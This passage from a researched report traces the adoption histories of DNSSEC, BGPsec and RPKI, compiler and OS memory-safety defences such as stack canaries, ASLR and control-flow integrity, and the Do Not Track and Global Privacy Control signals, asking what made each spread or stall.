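|---|---|---|
| Require everyone to adopt | Not possible for DNSSEC, since no government controls the whole internet | Avoiding a penalty adds to $s$ for everybody |
| Require some to adopt | US agencies and their suppliers | Supplies the first adopters |
| Bundle it with something useful | DNSSEC with stronger checks on email senders | Raises $s$ |
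| Make it useful inside one organisation | SSH, and fax machines between a company's own offices | One decision brings in many adopters |
| Coordinate a group | A technology consortium of financial firms | Several adopters start together |
| Subsidise it | Government money for free DNSSEC software | Lowers $c$ |

Protocols adopted inside organisations don't always spread beyond them. Companies used IPsec, a general standard for encrypting internet traffic, to connect employees to company networks, but Ozment and Schechter found that this had not helped it spread elsewhere.

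For DNSSEC, they expected that partial requirements, bundling and subsidies would together be enough for widespread adoption by those who would benefit, though they didn't say how quickly. Conditions then became more favourable. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw that made it much easier to plant false DNS answers, as Kaplan recounts in *Trust net*. That August, the White House told federal agencies to sign their .gov names. The root was signed in July 2010 and .com in March 2011.

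By the early 2020s, only about 4% of .com names had DNSSEC signatures, while roughly 30% of internet users relied on DNS services that checked them. Checking is easier to spread because Google or a large internet provider can start doing it for all its users at once, whereas each domain owner has to arrange for signing. Ozment and Schechter had expected domain sellers to be a minor obstacle, since customers could switch to any seller that supported DNSSEC. But in a 2013 mailing-list exchange, *Why are some protocols hard to deploy?*, the owner of toad.com was still asking for a good, cheap, reliable one that did. Website encryption probably also reduced demand for DNSSEC, since it often lets a browser detect that it has reached the wrong server.

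The forecast was careful enough that low adoption doesn't strictly refute it, since perhaps few owners would benefit. But if so, the forecast is little help in predicting how much adoption to expect, and the case counts against the idea that a forcing event plus a partial requirement will usually be enough.

### S-BGP and BGPsec

The internet consists of more than 75,000 separately run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach and through which other networks. Ordinary BGP does not verify these announcements, so a network can misdirect traffic by claiming addresses that belong to someone else or inventing a short path to them.

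BBN, a US research firm working under contract to DARPA, designed Secure BGP, or S-BGP, to prevent both. Kent, Lynn and colleagues (2000), in *Secure Border Gateway Protocol (S-BGP)*, already treated processing, bandwidth and storage as obstacles to adoption. Certificates record who holds each block of addresses, and every network signs an announcement before passing it on. In BGPsec, the later standard version, the network at step $i$ produces the signature

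$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{k_i}(p,\; N_{i+1},\; \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{i-1}),$$

where $k_i$ is its private key, $p$ is the block of addresses and $N_{i+1}$ is the neighbour that will receive the announcement. Naming the neighbour stops another network from copying the signatures and inserting itself into the path.

If one network on the path doesn't support the signatures, its router discards them and the networks beyond it can't verify the path. APNIC's *BGP topics from IETF 126* (2026) concludes that the method works only if deployment is comprehensive. The simple model therefore overestimates the benefit of adopting S-BGP. Suppose networks adopt at random and a route crosses four of them. If half of all networks have adopted, the chance that all four have is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. At 90% adoption, it is only 66%. The first few adopters may add almost nothing to each other's security,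 so $b$ may be close to zero at the start, when it matters most, and rise only as adoption becomes widespread.

BBN's paper *Transitioning Secure Border Gateway Protocol (S-BGP) into the Internet* (Kent, Lynn and Seo, 2004) calls deploying S-BGP "a classic chicken-and-egg problem" among address registries, router makers and internet providers. DARPA paid BBN to solve it. Besides publishing a design, BBN wrote a reference version of the software and tools for network operators, and worked with the North American address registry. In October 2002 it spent a day with about half a dozen influential engineers, and by its own account, most left thinking S-BGP could be viable. At a demonstration for US officials in January 2003, an attack on BGP sent a web browser to the wrong server when the browser's network lacked S-BGP, but the attack failed when the network had it.

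Neither planned trial took place. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, was moving offices and reorganising. Genuity, an internet provider, received the software in April 2002 but couldn't spare the staff to test it, and later went bankrupt. BBN had persuaded people and supplied working code, but it had nobody inside a network to integrate the code.

BGPsec became a standard in 2017. In May 2025, researchers at SIDN Labs, part of the organisation that runs the Dutch .nl domain, reported in APNIC's *BGPsec* (2025) that no network used the protocol in production and that they knew of no hardware router that supported it. They tested five experimental software routers, and one crashed when it received a BGPsec message from another. They attributed the lack of adoption partly to the extra processing and memory BGPsec requires and the small benefit to early adopters.

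### Ten networks that could have tipped the rest

*Let the Market Drive Deployment* (Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, 2011) proposed a way to get internet providers to adopt S-BGP or a similar protocol even if nobody cared about security. Many providers earn more when they carry more of their customers' traffic. If networks preferred signed routes whenever two routes were otherwise equally good, a provider could win traffic by adopting such a protocol.

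They simulated this on a map of about 36,000 networks. In each round a provider changed its decision, in either direction, if it expected

$$u_{\text{new}} > (1 + \theta)\,u_{\text{old}},$$

where $u$ is its customer traffic and $\theta$ stands for the cost of the change. Networks with no customers of their own, about 85% of the total, got a cheaper version that signed their own announcements and left the checking to their providers.

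In the main simulation, $\theta$ was 5% and there were ten initial adopters: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Akamai and Limelight, plus the carriers Sprint, Verizon, AT&T, Level 3 and Cogent. In one typical case, two providers offered Sprint equally good routes to the same customer. The provider losing the traffic adopted to take it, and three rounds later its rival adopted to win it back. Such contests spread until 85% of networks had adopted and 65% of paths were secure. Most adopters ended up with about as much traffic as they started with, while providers that never adopted lost 13% on average.

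The result depended on cost and on which networks adopted first. At higher costs, 200 networks chosen at random had much less influence than the five best-connected carriers. When $\theta$ was 50%, even the 200 best-connected carriers brought in only 53% of networks, nearly all of them small ones using the cheap version. At least 10% of providers could also reach a point where they would gain by switching the protection off again for at least one destination.

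Randy Bush, the network engineer who had arranged BBN's 2002 workshop, objected in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics* (2011) that the simulation assumed providers always prefer routes through their customers. He said several of the largest had for decades preferred routes through their peers. Goldberg (2011) replied that the paper was about which strategy would work best for people who already wanted wide adoption. The paper includes the caveat that its model "cannot be predictive".

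Fourteen years later BGPsec had no production users, compared with 85% of networks in the simulation. The predicted chain reaction was never tested, because the ten networks that were meant to start it didn't adopt BGPsec. The simulation began with those networks already using it, which left out the hardest part, getting them to adopt it. A carrier that wanted to go first in 2025 could not have bought a router that supported BGPsec, and the model doesn't include router makers.

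### RPKI, the part of S-BGP that spread

S-BGP needed certificates that recorded who held which addresses. In 2002 BBN generalized its specification for these certificates so that other systems could use them. APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, had already shown interest. The format became an internet standard and the basis of the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which is now in use. RPKI's descent from BBN's design is recorded in dated documents.

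With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record that names the networks allowed to announce it. Other networks download these records to an ordinary server, which checks the signatures and gives their routers a list. A router then compares the network that originates each route with the list and can reject routes that don't match. The router does no cryptography, and the networks in the middle of the path don't have to take part.

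By May 2024, records covered more than half of the routes in IPv4, the older and larger version of internet addressing, and Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) gives a higher figure for 2026. The number of addresses covered grew by 10% in 2025, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). These figures measure how widely holders have published records, but the records protect nobody unless other networks reject bad routes. AT&T, one of the ten early adopters in the simulation, began rejecting them in 2019, and other large carriers followed. Gill and colleagues may therefore have been right that well-connected networks matter, although the networks chose a less demanding design.

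RPKI has little stand-alone benefit, since publishers and checkers depend on each other. In the simple model it can still spread if $c$ is small: with $s = 0$, $b = 2$ and $c = 4$, two earlier adopters are enough. One large carrier that checks routes also protects the many networks behind it. But large services checked DNSSEC signatures too, and few domain owners signed. RPKI most likely spread further because of who had to act. It needed some tens of thousands of networks, whose professional staff knew about stolen routes, while DNSSEC needed the owners of well over a hundred million .com names, most of whom had never heard of the threat.

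RPKI is easier to deploy than BGPsec but protects less. In August 2022 attackers diverted traffic meant for Amazon addresses used by Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency service. Their false route listed a genuine Amazon network as its origin, so it passed the RPKI check. BGPsec would have exposed the forged path if the networks along the route had used it.

Engineers are now trying to close this gap without signing every step. In a scheme called ASPA, each network publishes a signed list of its providers, and other networks reject any path that contradicts the list. An attacker can add a listed provider to the forged path, but APNIC (2026) notes that this makes the path longer, so other networks are less likely to choose it. Bruijnzeels (2026), in *ASPA RPKI BGP Path Verification*, notes that routers again need no cryptography, so modest hardware is enough. In the simulations in *Securing BGP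 ASAP*, ASPA gave significant protection even with partial adoption, and far more than BGPsec. By February 2026, soon after the first registries began to support these lists, about 0.5% of networks had published one. All five regional registries expected to support them by the end of the year.

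## Defences against memory attacks, from 1998

C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, let a program write past the end of the memory reserved for a piece of data. Attackers have used this to take over computers since at least the Morris worm of 1988. Defences against these attacks don't have the problem that held back BGPsec, because they make a program safer even if nobody else installs them. Even so, most of the defences that universities and volunteers have proposed went unused, though a few now run on nearly every desktop computer and phone.

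### A buffer overflow

Suppose a program asks for a name and copies it into a buffer, a block of memory with room for 64 characters. The buffer is on the stack, where the program keeps temporary data for the functions it is running. Nearby is the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current function ends. On a 32-bit machine, a simplified layout looks like this:

| Bytes | Ordinary program | Program with a canary |
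|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | Buffer | Buffer |
| 64–67 | Return address | Canary |
| 68–71 | Other data | Return address |

If the ordinary program doesn't check the length of the name, an attacker can send 68 bytes. The first 64 fill the buffer with machine instructions, and the last four overwrite the return address with the address of the buffer. When the function ends, the processor jumps into the buffer and runs the attacker's instructions with the program's rights. An attacker who knows only roughly where the buffer is can begin with a long run of do-nothing instructions, since a jump to any of them leads to the attacker's code.

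A programmer can usually fix such a bug in minutes after somebody finds it, but large programs contain many that nobody has found.

### The stack canary

*StackGuard* (1998), by Cowan, Pu and colleagues at the Oregon Graduate Institute, described a way to stop these attacks without finding the bugs. With DARPA funding, they changed fewer than 100 lines of GCC, the free compiler that most Linux developers used, so that the programs it produced would protect themselves.

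1. When the program starts, it picks random numbers.
2. On entering a function, it writes one of them, the canary, between the buffer and the return address.
3. Just before the function returns, it checks that the canary is still the same.
4. If the canary has changed, the program stops.

An overflow fills memory in order, so it can't reach the return address without overwriting the canary. To restore the canary, an attacker would have to guess a 32-bit number. Later versions used a fixed canary made of characters that stop C's text-copying functions, such as the zero byte. The attacker knows that value, but a function that copies it stops before reaching the return address.

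Programs needed recompiling but no editing, and they still worked with unprotected libraries. The team ran real attacks against eight vulnerable programs, and every attack succeeded against the ordinary version and failed against the protected one. Two of the attacks did not target a return address, and they failed only because StackGuard had shifted other data in memory. Both worked again after the team adjusted them.

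With the early version, a protected copy of GCC took 7% longer to compile a program, and ctags, a small tool that indexes source code, took 42% to 80% longer. The team thought this slowdown acceptable because only programs with administrator rights needed the protection, and these seldom use much processor time.

Microsoft offered a similar check, called /GS, in its Visual C++ .NET compiler by February 2002. In a second paper called *StackGuard* (2003), Wagle and Cowan reported that /GS used exactly the same algorithm for the return address as a 1999 version of their own design. That suggests their design influenced Microsoft's, but they had an interest in reporting a match, and Microsoft's source code was closed.

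GCC took longer, even though StackGuard had started as a patch to it. GCC's internals changed so much that the StackGuard team had to rewrite the whole patch twice. Early versions of the patch also caused problems for a debugger, part of the Mozilla browser and IBM's Java compiler, which all relied on the return address being in its usual place. Hiroaki Etoh of IBM meanwhile developed a rival patch called ProPolice. It added canaries only to functions with text buffers, and rearranged variables so that an overflow was less likely to reach anything important. In *gcc stack-smashing protector (for gcc-2.95.3)*, Etoh (2001) told GCC's developers that he had used ProPolice to build complete protected versions of FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, and that people were running them without trouble.

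This thorough demonstration didn't get the patch accepted. In January 2003 a reviewer on GCC's mailing list was still asking for documentation, tests and an option name that looked less like a trademark. Wagle and Cowan argued for StackGuard that year. In May 2005 Richard Henderson of Red Hat posted a new implementation to the list. He credited IBM's design, but his patch added 757 lines where IBM's had added 3,197, partly because newer versions of GCC made it easy to arrange variables in advance. His colleague Ulrich Drepper called IBM's patch "problematic at best" in *Pro Police stack detector and GCC 4.1* (2005).

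The canary reached the standard version of GCC in release 4.1, about eight years after StackGuard. Two outside teams had supplied working code and protected whole operating systems with it, but GCC lacked the feature until someone who knew the compiler well rewrote the code. This is fairly strong support for the integrator condition. The link to the outside design is also clear, since Henderson named that design.

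### Address randomisation

The attacker in the 64-byte example also needs to know where the buffer is. In July 2001 PaX, a volunteer project that strengthened Linux, introduced address space layout randomisation to make the buffer's location hard to predict. Each time a program starts, the operating system places its stack, libraries and other regions at random positions. According to PaX's design document, the aim is to make a class of attacks fail "with a quantifiable probability". A wrong guess will usually crash the program, which gives administrators a chance to notice the attack.

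With $k$ random bits there are $2^k$ equally likely positions. If the layout stays the same between attempts, an attacker who tries the positions in turn needs on average

$$\frac{2^k+1}{2}$$

guesses. If the layout changes after every attempt, the average is $2^k$. Constant reshuffling therefore only about doubles the work, which is worth one extra bit. In *On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham, Page and colleagues took over a web server protected by PaX in an average of 216 seconds. They concluded that on 32-bit machines the method did little except slow down worms. But every added bit doubles the time, so at the same speed 20 more bits would stretch 216 seconds to about seven years. Processors with 64-bit addresses have room for them.

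Operating systems adopted address space layout randomisation at very different speeds, according to the history in isopenbsdsecu.re's *ASLR*. OpenBSD added a random offset to the stack in August 2001, turned it on by default in February 2002 and randomised libraries in November 2003. Linux randomised stacks and libraries by default in 2005, using Arjan van de Ven's version, and Windows Vista introduced randomisation in 2006. FreeBSD followed in 2023. In *Add -fstack-protector support the the kernel* (2006), van de Ven also proposed patches to protect the Linux kernel itself with canaries, another outside design.

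None of these systems adopted PaX's whole patch, but in 2023 OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, credited PaX with the invention. The site that reports this is scathing about OpenBSD, so it had little reason to make up a generous remark by de Raadt.

The people involved acknowledged that the idea spread because it was easy to adopt, even though it gave limited protection. OpenBSD's developer wrote in 2001 that the random offset gave no real security but made attacks slightly harder and was "really cheap". A decade later PaX's author said randomisation was worthwhile "due to its low cost, not due to its high benefit".

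### Control-flow integrity

As processors gained the ability to mark data as non-executable, the instructions in the attacker's 64 bytes stopped being useful, so attackers turned to code already in the program. By writing a series of false return addresses, they could make the processor run fragments of that code one after another, a technique called return-oriented programming.

In 2005, Martín Abadi and three colleagues proposed a general defence called control-flow integrity. They worked at Microsoft Research and at universities, so the design came only partly from outside industry. In *Control-Flow Integrity* (2016), Burow, Carr and colleagues divide each such method into an analysis before the program runs and a check while it runs.

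The analysis deals with jumps whose destination the program looks up in memory. For example, a menu may store the address of either a save function or a print function and then call whichever is stored. For each such jump $j$, a tool works out the set $T_j$ of legitimate destinations, here save and print. If the stored address is $t$ when the jump comes, the program continues only if

$$t \in T_j.$$

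The attacker can still corrupt the address, but can no longer use it to jump anywhere else.

The sets are hard to get right. Software can't always tell from the code which functions a jump might reach, so it has to include some that are never needed there. It also has to examine the whole program at once, while real programs load libraries that other people built and may update tomorrow. The original implementation avoided this problem by putting every function that a program might call indirectly into one large set,

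$$U = T_1 \cup T_2 \cup \dots \cup T_n,$$

which is easier to maintain but gives the attacker more choice. Returns need something stricter, because a common function may have hundreds of callers and only one is correct at any moment. A shadow stack solves this by keeping a second copy of each return address and comparing the two before the function returns.

### Worms and Microsoft's security drive

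Worms including Code Red (July 2001), Slammer (January 2003) and Blaster (August 2003) exploited buffer overflows in Microsoft's products while these designs were new. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features, and the company then paused work on Windows for a security review. This pressure explains only part of what happened, though it looks like a forcing event.

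StackGuard appeared more than three years before the Code Red worm. Microsoft released Visual C++ with /GS within a month of Gates's memo, too soon for the memo to have caused it. The worms and the security drive more plausibly explain Microsoft's next steps. In 2004 it released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which had core components compiled using /GS and supported non-executable data, and it added randomisation in Vista. These steps gave ordinary users protection that had previously been optional for developers. The worms are a weaker explanation for the adoption of defences in Linux and OpenBSD, which both had randomisation before Windows did, even though the largest worms attacked Windows.

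The worms also did not lead to the adoption of a much stronger defence. In the mid-1990s Richard Jones and Paul Kelly of Imperial College London had released a GCC patch that checked whether pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) stayed within the right array. Like StackGuard, it was a university patch to GCC against these attacks and worked with ordinary compiled code. It stopped many attacks that a canary misses, but Wagle and Cowan estimated that it made programs 10 to 30 times slower, and it sometimes raised false alarms. Both patches were available to GCC's users when the worms spread, but only StackGuard's faster design became standard.

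### The 2013 survey and the 10% threshold

By 2013 researchers had published many more defences, and Szekeres, Payer and colleagues asked in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") why so few were in use. They compared the designs by protection, cost and compatibility. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In use | Compatibility problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
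| Stack canary | 0% | 5% | Yes | None |
| Address randomisation | 0% | 0% | Yes | Needs movable code |
| Randomising the main program too, on 32-bit machines | 10% | 26% | No | Needs movable code |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No | Error handling that skips normal returns |
| Control-flow integrity (2005 version) | 16% | 45% | No | Unprotected libraries, separately built parts |
| Baggy Bounds Checking | 60% | 127% | No | None |
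| SoftBound | 67% | 150% | No | Unprotected libraries |
| SoftBound with CETS | 116% | 300% | No | Unprotected libraries |

The last row is full memory safety, added to existing C code. For each pointer $p$, SoftBound records the lowest valid address $b$ and the end $e$ of the object it belongs to. Before the program reads or writes $s$ bytes there, it checks that

$$b \le p \quad\text{and}\quad p+s \le e.$$

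CETS also gives every object an identity, so that the program can tell when it is about to use memory it has already given up. The compatibility problem comes from old libraries, which may move a pointer without updating its record and so cause a false alarm. (Rust and CHERI also prevent these errors.)

Szekeres and colleagues concluded that designs with more than roughly 10% overhead tend not to be widely adopted. Some people in industry wanted less than 5%, which was also the limit in a security contest that Microsoft ran in 2012. The best evidence for the 10% figure comes from address randomisation on 32-bit machines. Randomising the address of the main program as well as its libraries added about 10% overhead, and most Linux distributions left the main program at a fixed address. The overhead was probably the reason, because the kind of protection and the compatibility requirement were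 the same as for the libraries.

That shows a 10% overhead was enough to prevent one defence from being adopted, but not that a defence with a lower overhead would be. Every defence in use had an average overhead of about zero, and the lowest overhead among the unused ones in the table was 5%, so a threshold of 3% would fit these figures equally well. The 5% figure also came from the survey team's own simple shadow stack, which didn't protect the second copy from attackers. A safer version might have had a higher overhead.

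Compatibility mattered too. Szekeres and colleagues blamed the failure of control-flow integrity more on incompatibility than on speed. They also blamed incompatibility for the failure of PointGuard, a design from Cowan's group that encrypted pointers and worked with neither unmodified source code nor existing libraries. The group had already attracted attention with StackGuard, so obscurity is a poor explanation for PointGuard's failure.

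However, the survey can't separate the two causes, because most of the unused designs were slow and also had compatibility problems. Baggy Bounds Checking had no listed compatibility problem, which suggests that a 60% slowdown is enough to stop adoption by itself. There is no equally clear case of a design that caused no slowdown and failed only because of compatibility. Non-executable data, which caused no slowdown, is closer to a counterexample, because companies deployed it even though it conflicted with programs that generate code as they run, such as browsers.

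The overhead figures are also rough, because Szekeres and colleagues mostly took them from the tools' own developers, who had used different machines and test programs. StackGuard's canaries slowed whole programs by 7% to 80% in 1998, whereas the survey gives canaries an average slowdown of 0%. Some of the difference reflects the choice of test programs, and some is real improvement, because compilers began skipping functions that didn't need a canary. A design's slowdown when it is first demonstrated may therefore be a bad guide to its slowdown after a few years of engineering.

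John Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, thought people were giving too much weight to the slowdown. In *Memory Safe C/C++* (2013), he suggested that companies might be avoiding slowdowns because they feel them immediately, while the harm from an attack comes later. Rogers saw the same disadvantage in preventive innovations generally. Regehr wanted a major Linux distribution such as Ubuntu to turn on the best available memory-safety tool by default and let people with slow machines opt out. The survey's lead author replied in the comments that the complete tools still made programs two to four times slower, and that none was good enough to choose. No major distribution turned on such a tool by default.

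The defences with low enough overhead to be adopted were far from complete. Szekeres and colleagues listed six attacks from 2011 and 2012 that got past both randomisation and non-executable data. Each made the program reveal an address, so the attacker no longer had to guess. In five of the six, the attacker could use a script running inside a program such as a browser or Flash. If adoption depends mainly on very low overhead, the most widely adopted designs will not necessarily stop the most attacks.

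### Control-flow integrity after 2014

Control-flow integrity eventually reached mainstream products in forms with lower overhead. Microsoft introduced Control Flow Guard in Windows in late 2014 and in its compiler in 2015. It checks calls against a table of valid functions, in effect using the large set $U$ for every call, and doesn't check returns. Clang, a compiler that Apple and Google use, gained a stricter version in 2015. This version allows only functions whose type matches the call, but the compiler must process most of the program at once. Google used it for the kernel of its Pixel 3 phone in 2018.

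By 2016, Burow and colleagues had found that published versions had overheads between 0% and 20%, with differences too small to compare reliably across machines. Nearly all were claimed to remove more than 99% of the places an attacker could jump to. But removing 99% of a million possible destinations leaves 10,000, and researchers had shown that attackers could often succeed using the ones that remained.

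Szekeres and colleagues were too pessimistic about hardware. They had restricted their survey to software because they considered new hardware features "unrealistic", but Intel published a design for a hardware shadow stack in 2016 and began selling processors with it in 2020. The processor stores the second copy of each return address in memory that ordinary instructions can't change, and compares the copies on return. For other jumps, it only requires the destination to begin with a marker instruction, and any marker will do, so the allowed destinations again form the large set $U$. Processors based on Arm's designs can instead attach a short cryptographic code to an address and check the code before using the address. Apple adopted this method for iPhones in 2018.

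Programmers had been building shadow stacks in software since about 2000, so the idea took roughly two decades to reach Intel's chips. Linux didn't support Intel's version for ordinary programs until 2023. Some of the researchers who proposed control-flow integrity in 2005 worked at Microsoft, but Windows got only a weaker form of it, nine years later. This suggests that access to a company's product teams can't easily make up for high overhead and poor compatibility.

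Hardware support doesn't always solve these problems. In 2015 Intel began selling processors with MPX, a set of instructions for checking array bounds. Programs that used it were still considerably slower, and it worked poorly with some existing code. GCC dropped support in 2019 and Linux in 2020.

### Devices that left the defences out

Low overhead has not been enough to put canaries nearly everywhere. In *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996*, Yu, Del Nin and colleagues (2022) looked for them in routers, cameras, storage boxes and similar devices. They downloaded about 18,000 firmware images (the software manufacturers install on devices) from 38 vendors and extracted nearly three million program files. They chose Linux-based devices because their hardware can usually support the defences, and the standard Linux compilers had included the defences for years.

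| Defence | Embedded devices | Debian Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 29.7% | 85.3% |
| Main program ready for address randomisation | 11.6% | 94.0% |
| Non-executable stack | 76.2% | 99.7% |

Two makers of storage devices, Synology and QNAP, supplied most of the protected files. Without them, the figure for canaries drops from 29.7% to 3.3%. Protection was not clearly improving, either. Among 279,000 program files that the researchers could follow from one firmware version to another, more than 99% kept the same protections or lack of them. Devices with more exposure to the internet were no better protected than others.

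This seems to be mostly because of how vendors build their products. Many use Buildroot, a tool that assembles a small Linux system automatically, and it didn't fully support canaries until 2013. The versions they used were five years old on average. Vendors also copied finished program files from product to product, and sometimes from other companies, without adding canaries, which requires rebuilding the file. Only 8.9% of the files were unique.

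The study is an imperfect test of whether keeping the slowdown small is enough to get defences adopted. On a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, Yu and colleagues measured a 6.6% slowdown from canaries and 10.9% from all the defences together, close to the level at which Szekeres and colleagues expected resistance. They also chose not to contact the vendors, who might have explained why the protections were missing. But the slowdown can't have been prohibitive for this kind of product, because AVM, which makes home routers, had canaries in 81.5% of its files, while 11 other vendors had none.

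A more likely explanation is that the defences were on by default in Debian's compiler, so Debian's developers got them without doing anything. A router company still using a 2012 copy of Buildroot would have had to replace its tools, rebuild its software and test it again, and its customers would probably not have noticed the difference.

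## Do Not Track and contact tracing, 2009 to 2026

Do Not Track, a privacy signal for web browsers, met opposition because advertising companies that honored it would give up data that earned them money. The router makers that left out canaries had no particular objection to them.

A news page usually contains material from several companies. When someone opens it, the browser also requests an advert from an ad network and sends the network's cookie, a short text the network stored in that browser earlier. If the person also visits a shoe shop and a medical site that use the same network, the network can connect all three visits. In 2009 people could opt out by collecting an opt-out cookie from each network, but there were more than 100 networks. People who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted the opt-outs.

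The researcher Christopher Soghoian wrote a Firefox add-on that kept these opt-out cookies in place. Soghoian (2011), in *The History of the Do Not Track Header*, recalls begging Mozilla to take it over. Mozilla didn't want to maintain a list of 100 cookies, and one of its vice-presidents suggested a header instead, a line of text that the browser attaches to every request. In July 2009 Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a prototype, which took Stamm only a few minutes. Soghoian presented it to advertising companies that month, and none was interested. The Future of Privacy Forum, the think tank that hosted the meeting, gives a similar account in *Breaking News*, saying that "few were open to the idea".

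The idea resurfaced in July 2010, when the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, mentioned a do-not-track list at a Senate hearing. Jonathan Mayer and Arvind Narayanan at Stanford developed the header further. With Stamm, who was by then at Mozilla, they submitted it as a draft internet standard, *Do Not Track* (2011). In its final form, the signal is just `DNT: 1`.

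Browsers adopted Do Not Track quickly, whereas the stack canary took about eight years to get into one compiler. According to Hoyt (2020), in *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track*, Firefox added it in January 2011, Internet Explorer in March, Safari in April and Chrome in November 2012.

### Why advertisers could ignore it

Soghoian described a chicken-and-egg problem in which no browser sent the Do Not Track header and no advertising network looked for it, each because the other didn't. By the end of 2012 the major browsers could send the header, but the networks still ignored it. *Privacy Preference Signals* (Hils, Woods and Böhme, 2021) counts nine companies that publicly supported the signal and puts the number of advertising-technology firms that did so at roughly zero.

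This suggests that the main obstacle was lost advertising income, rather than the lack of critical mass that helped to hold back DNSSEC. An ad network that honoured Do Not Track would lose income because it could no longer target some readers, while rivals that ignored it could go on selling targeted adverts. The network would also gain almost nothing from other adopters, so even support from every browser would not have been enough.

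The loss would grow as more people used the Do Not Track signal. In 2011 about 17% of Firefox users in the US had turned it on. In May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send it by default. In an open letter of protest, the Association of National Advertisers (ANA 2012) put Internet Explorer's US share at 43% and compared the change to removing that share of households from the television audience.

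Roy Fielding, who co-wrote the Do Not Track standard, wrote a patch that made Apache, the most common web server software, ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. IAPP (2012), a privacy professionals' association, quotes his reason: "The only reason DNT exists is to express a non-default option." The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, announced that companies needn't honour signals set by browser makers (SiliconANGLE, *Advertisers Shatter Microsoft’s ‘Do Not Track’ Plans*, 2012).

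The standard, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), supports Fielding's position. It requires browsers to send nothing until the user chooses, since the signal protects nobody unless recipients believe that a user chose to send it. But this left the designers with no good default, because most people would never turn the signal on themselves, and if it was already on, advertisers could dismiss it as Microsoft's preference.

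Microsoft's decision to turn on Do Not Track by default was probably more of an excuse than a reason for the industry's withdrawal. There is a case for blaming Microsoft, as some people do. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance had promised at the White House to honour a browser signal, though under its own definition of what companies had to stop doing. Another industry body left the standards group after Microsoft's announcement. But the advertisers didn't come back when Microsoft dropped the default in April 2015, and Twitter, which had honoured the signal, stopped in May 2017.

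A California law didn't help either, because from 2014 it only required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track. A site could comply by stating that it did not respond to it.

The Do Not Track standards group closed in January 2019, citing insufficient deployment. Apple removed the signal from Safari that March because so few people sent it that trackers could use it to recognise those who did. Firefox, the first major browser to add the signal, dropped it too, according to BetaNews' *Mozilla removes Do Not Track setting from Firefox and suggests an alternative* (2024). By then several browsers were blocking trackers' cookies themselves. Browser makers control what their browsers do, so this required no cooperation from advertisers, whereas Do Not Track protected users only if other companies' servers honoured the signal.

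### Global Privacy Control

In October 2020 Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University published Global Privacy Control (GPC), a signal very similar to Do Not Track. They worked with browser makers, nonprofits and publishers, including *The New York Times*.

| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | `DNT: 1` | `Sec-GPC: 1` |
| Request | Don't follow me across websites | Don't sell or share my data |
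| Browsers | All the major ones by November 2012 | Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo, but not Chrome, Safari or Edge as of October 2025 |
| US legal force | None | Binding in California and some other states |
| Response | Nine companies publicly in support | About 47% of sites with the industry's consent interfaces recorded the opt-out in 2025 |

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to stop companies selling or sharing their data, and sending a GPC signal counts as using that right. The law covers businesses with revenue of at least $25 million, those that sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, and those that earn half their revenue from such sales. The duty to obey GPC began in January 2021 in California, July 2024 in Colorado and January 2025 in Connecticut, according to *Exercising the CCPA Opt-out Right on Android* (2024). *Technical Report* (2025),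 a survey of web privacy proposals, reports that New Jersey also had this duty by November 2025.

The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 after California's attorney general accused it of ignoring GPC. Disney later paid $2.75 million, which Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* lists as the largest settlement under the act. In 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the farm-supply chain Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for ignoring opt-out signals. The attorneys general of Colorado and Connecticut have also brought cases (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, 2026).

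Even so, fewer than half of the websites that researchers could check obeyed the signal. In *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied sites that seemed to sell or share data and kept a readable record of each visitor's choice. Of these sites, 44% opted visitors out in every such record in December 2023, and 45% did in April 2024. About two-thirds of the sites that seemed to sell data kept no such record, so researchers could not check them this way.

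A website can also record an opt-out without acting on it. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 websites from Californian addresses, first without opting out and then opting out through GPC and other methods. Whichever method they used, 54% to 60% of the sites they could compare loaded material from fewer advertisers after the opt-out, but almost none stopped completely. Among sites with tracking pixels, invisible images that report a visit, only 5% to 7% removed them all. And 82.7% of advertisers never received a visitor's choice in either of the industry's standard formats. These figures don't prove that the companies broke the law, because the law lets a contractor handle data on a website's behalf and the contracts are private. Adverts also vary from one visit to the next, so some of the change would have happened anyway.

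The two signals are similar enough that comparing them is close to a natural experiment on legal force, and the result suggests that the law mattered a lot. Advertising companies almost entirely ignored the voluntary signal, while nearly half of the websites that researchers could check responded to the binding one. Do Not Track had more browser support, so browser support can't explain the difference.

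But other things had changed by 2020. GPC is a narrower request than Do Not Track, and some large publishers helped to design it. Privacy laws had also led many websites to install consent software, which can register a GPC signal automatically. Aziz and Wilson found the most popular product, OneTrust, on 17.8% of sites. Obeying GPC was much less work than obeying Do Not Track would have been in 2012. A better test would compare how the same websites treat visitors from California and visitors from a state without such a law.

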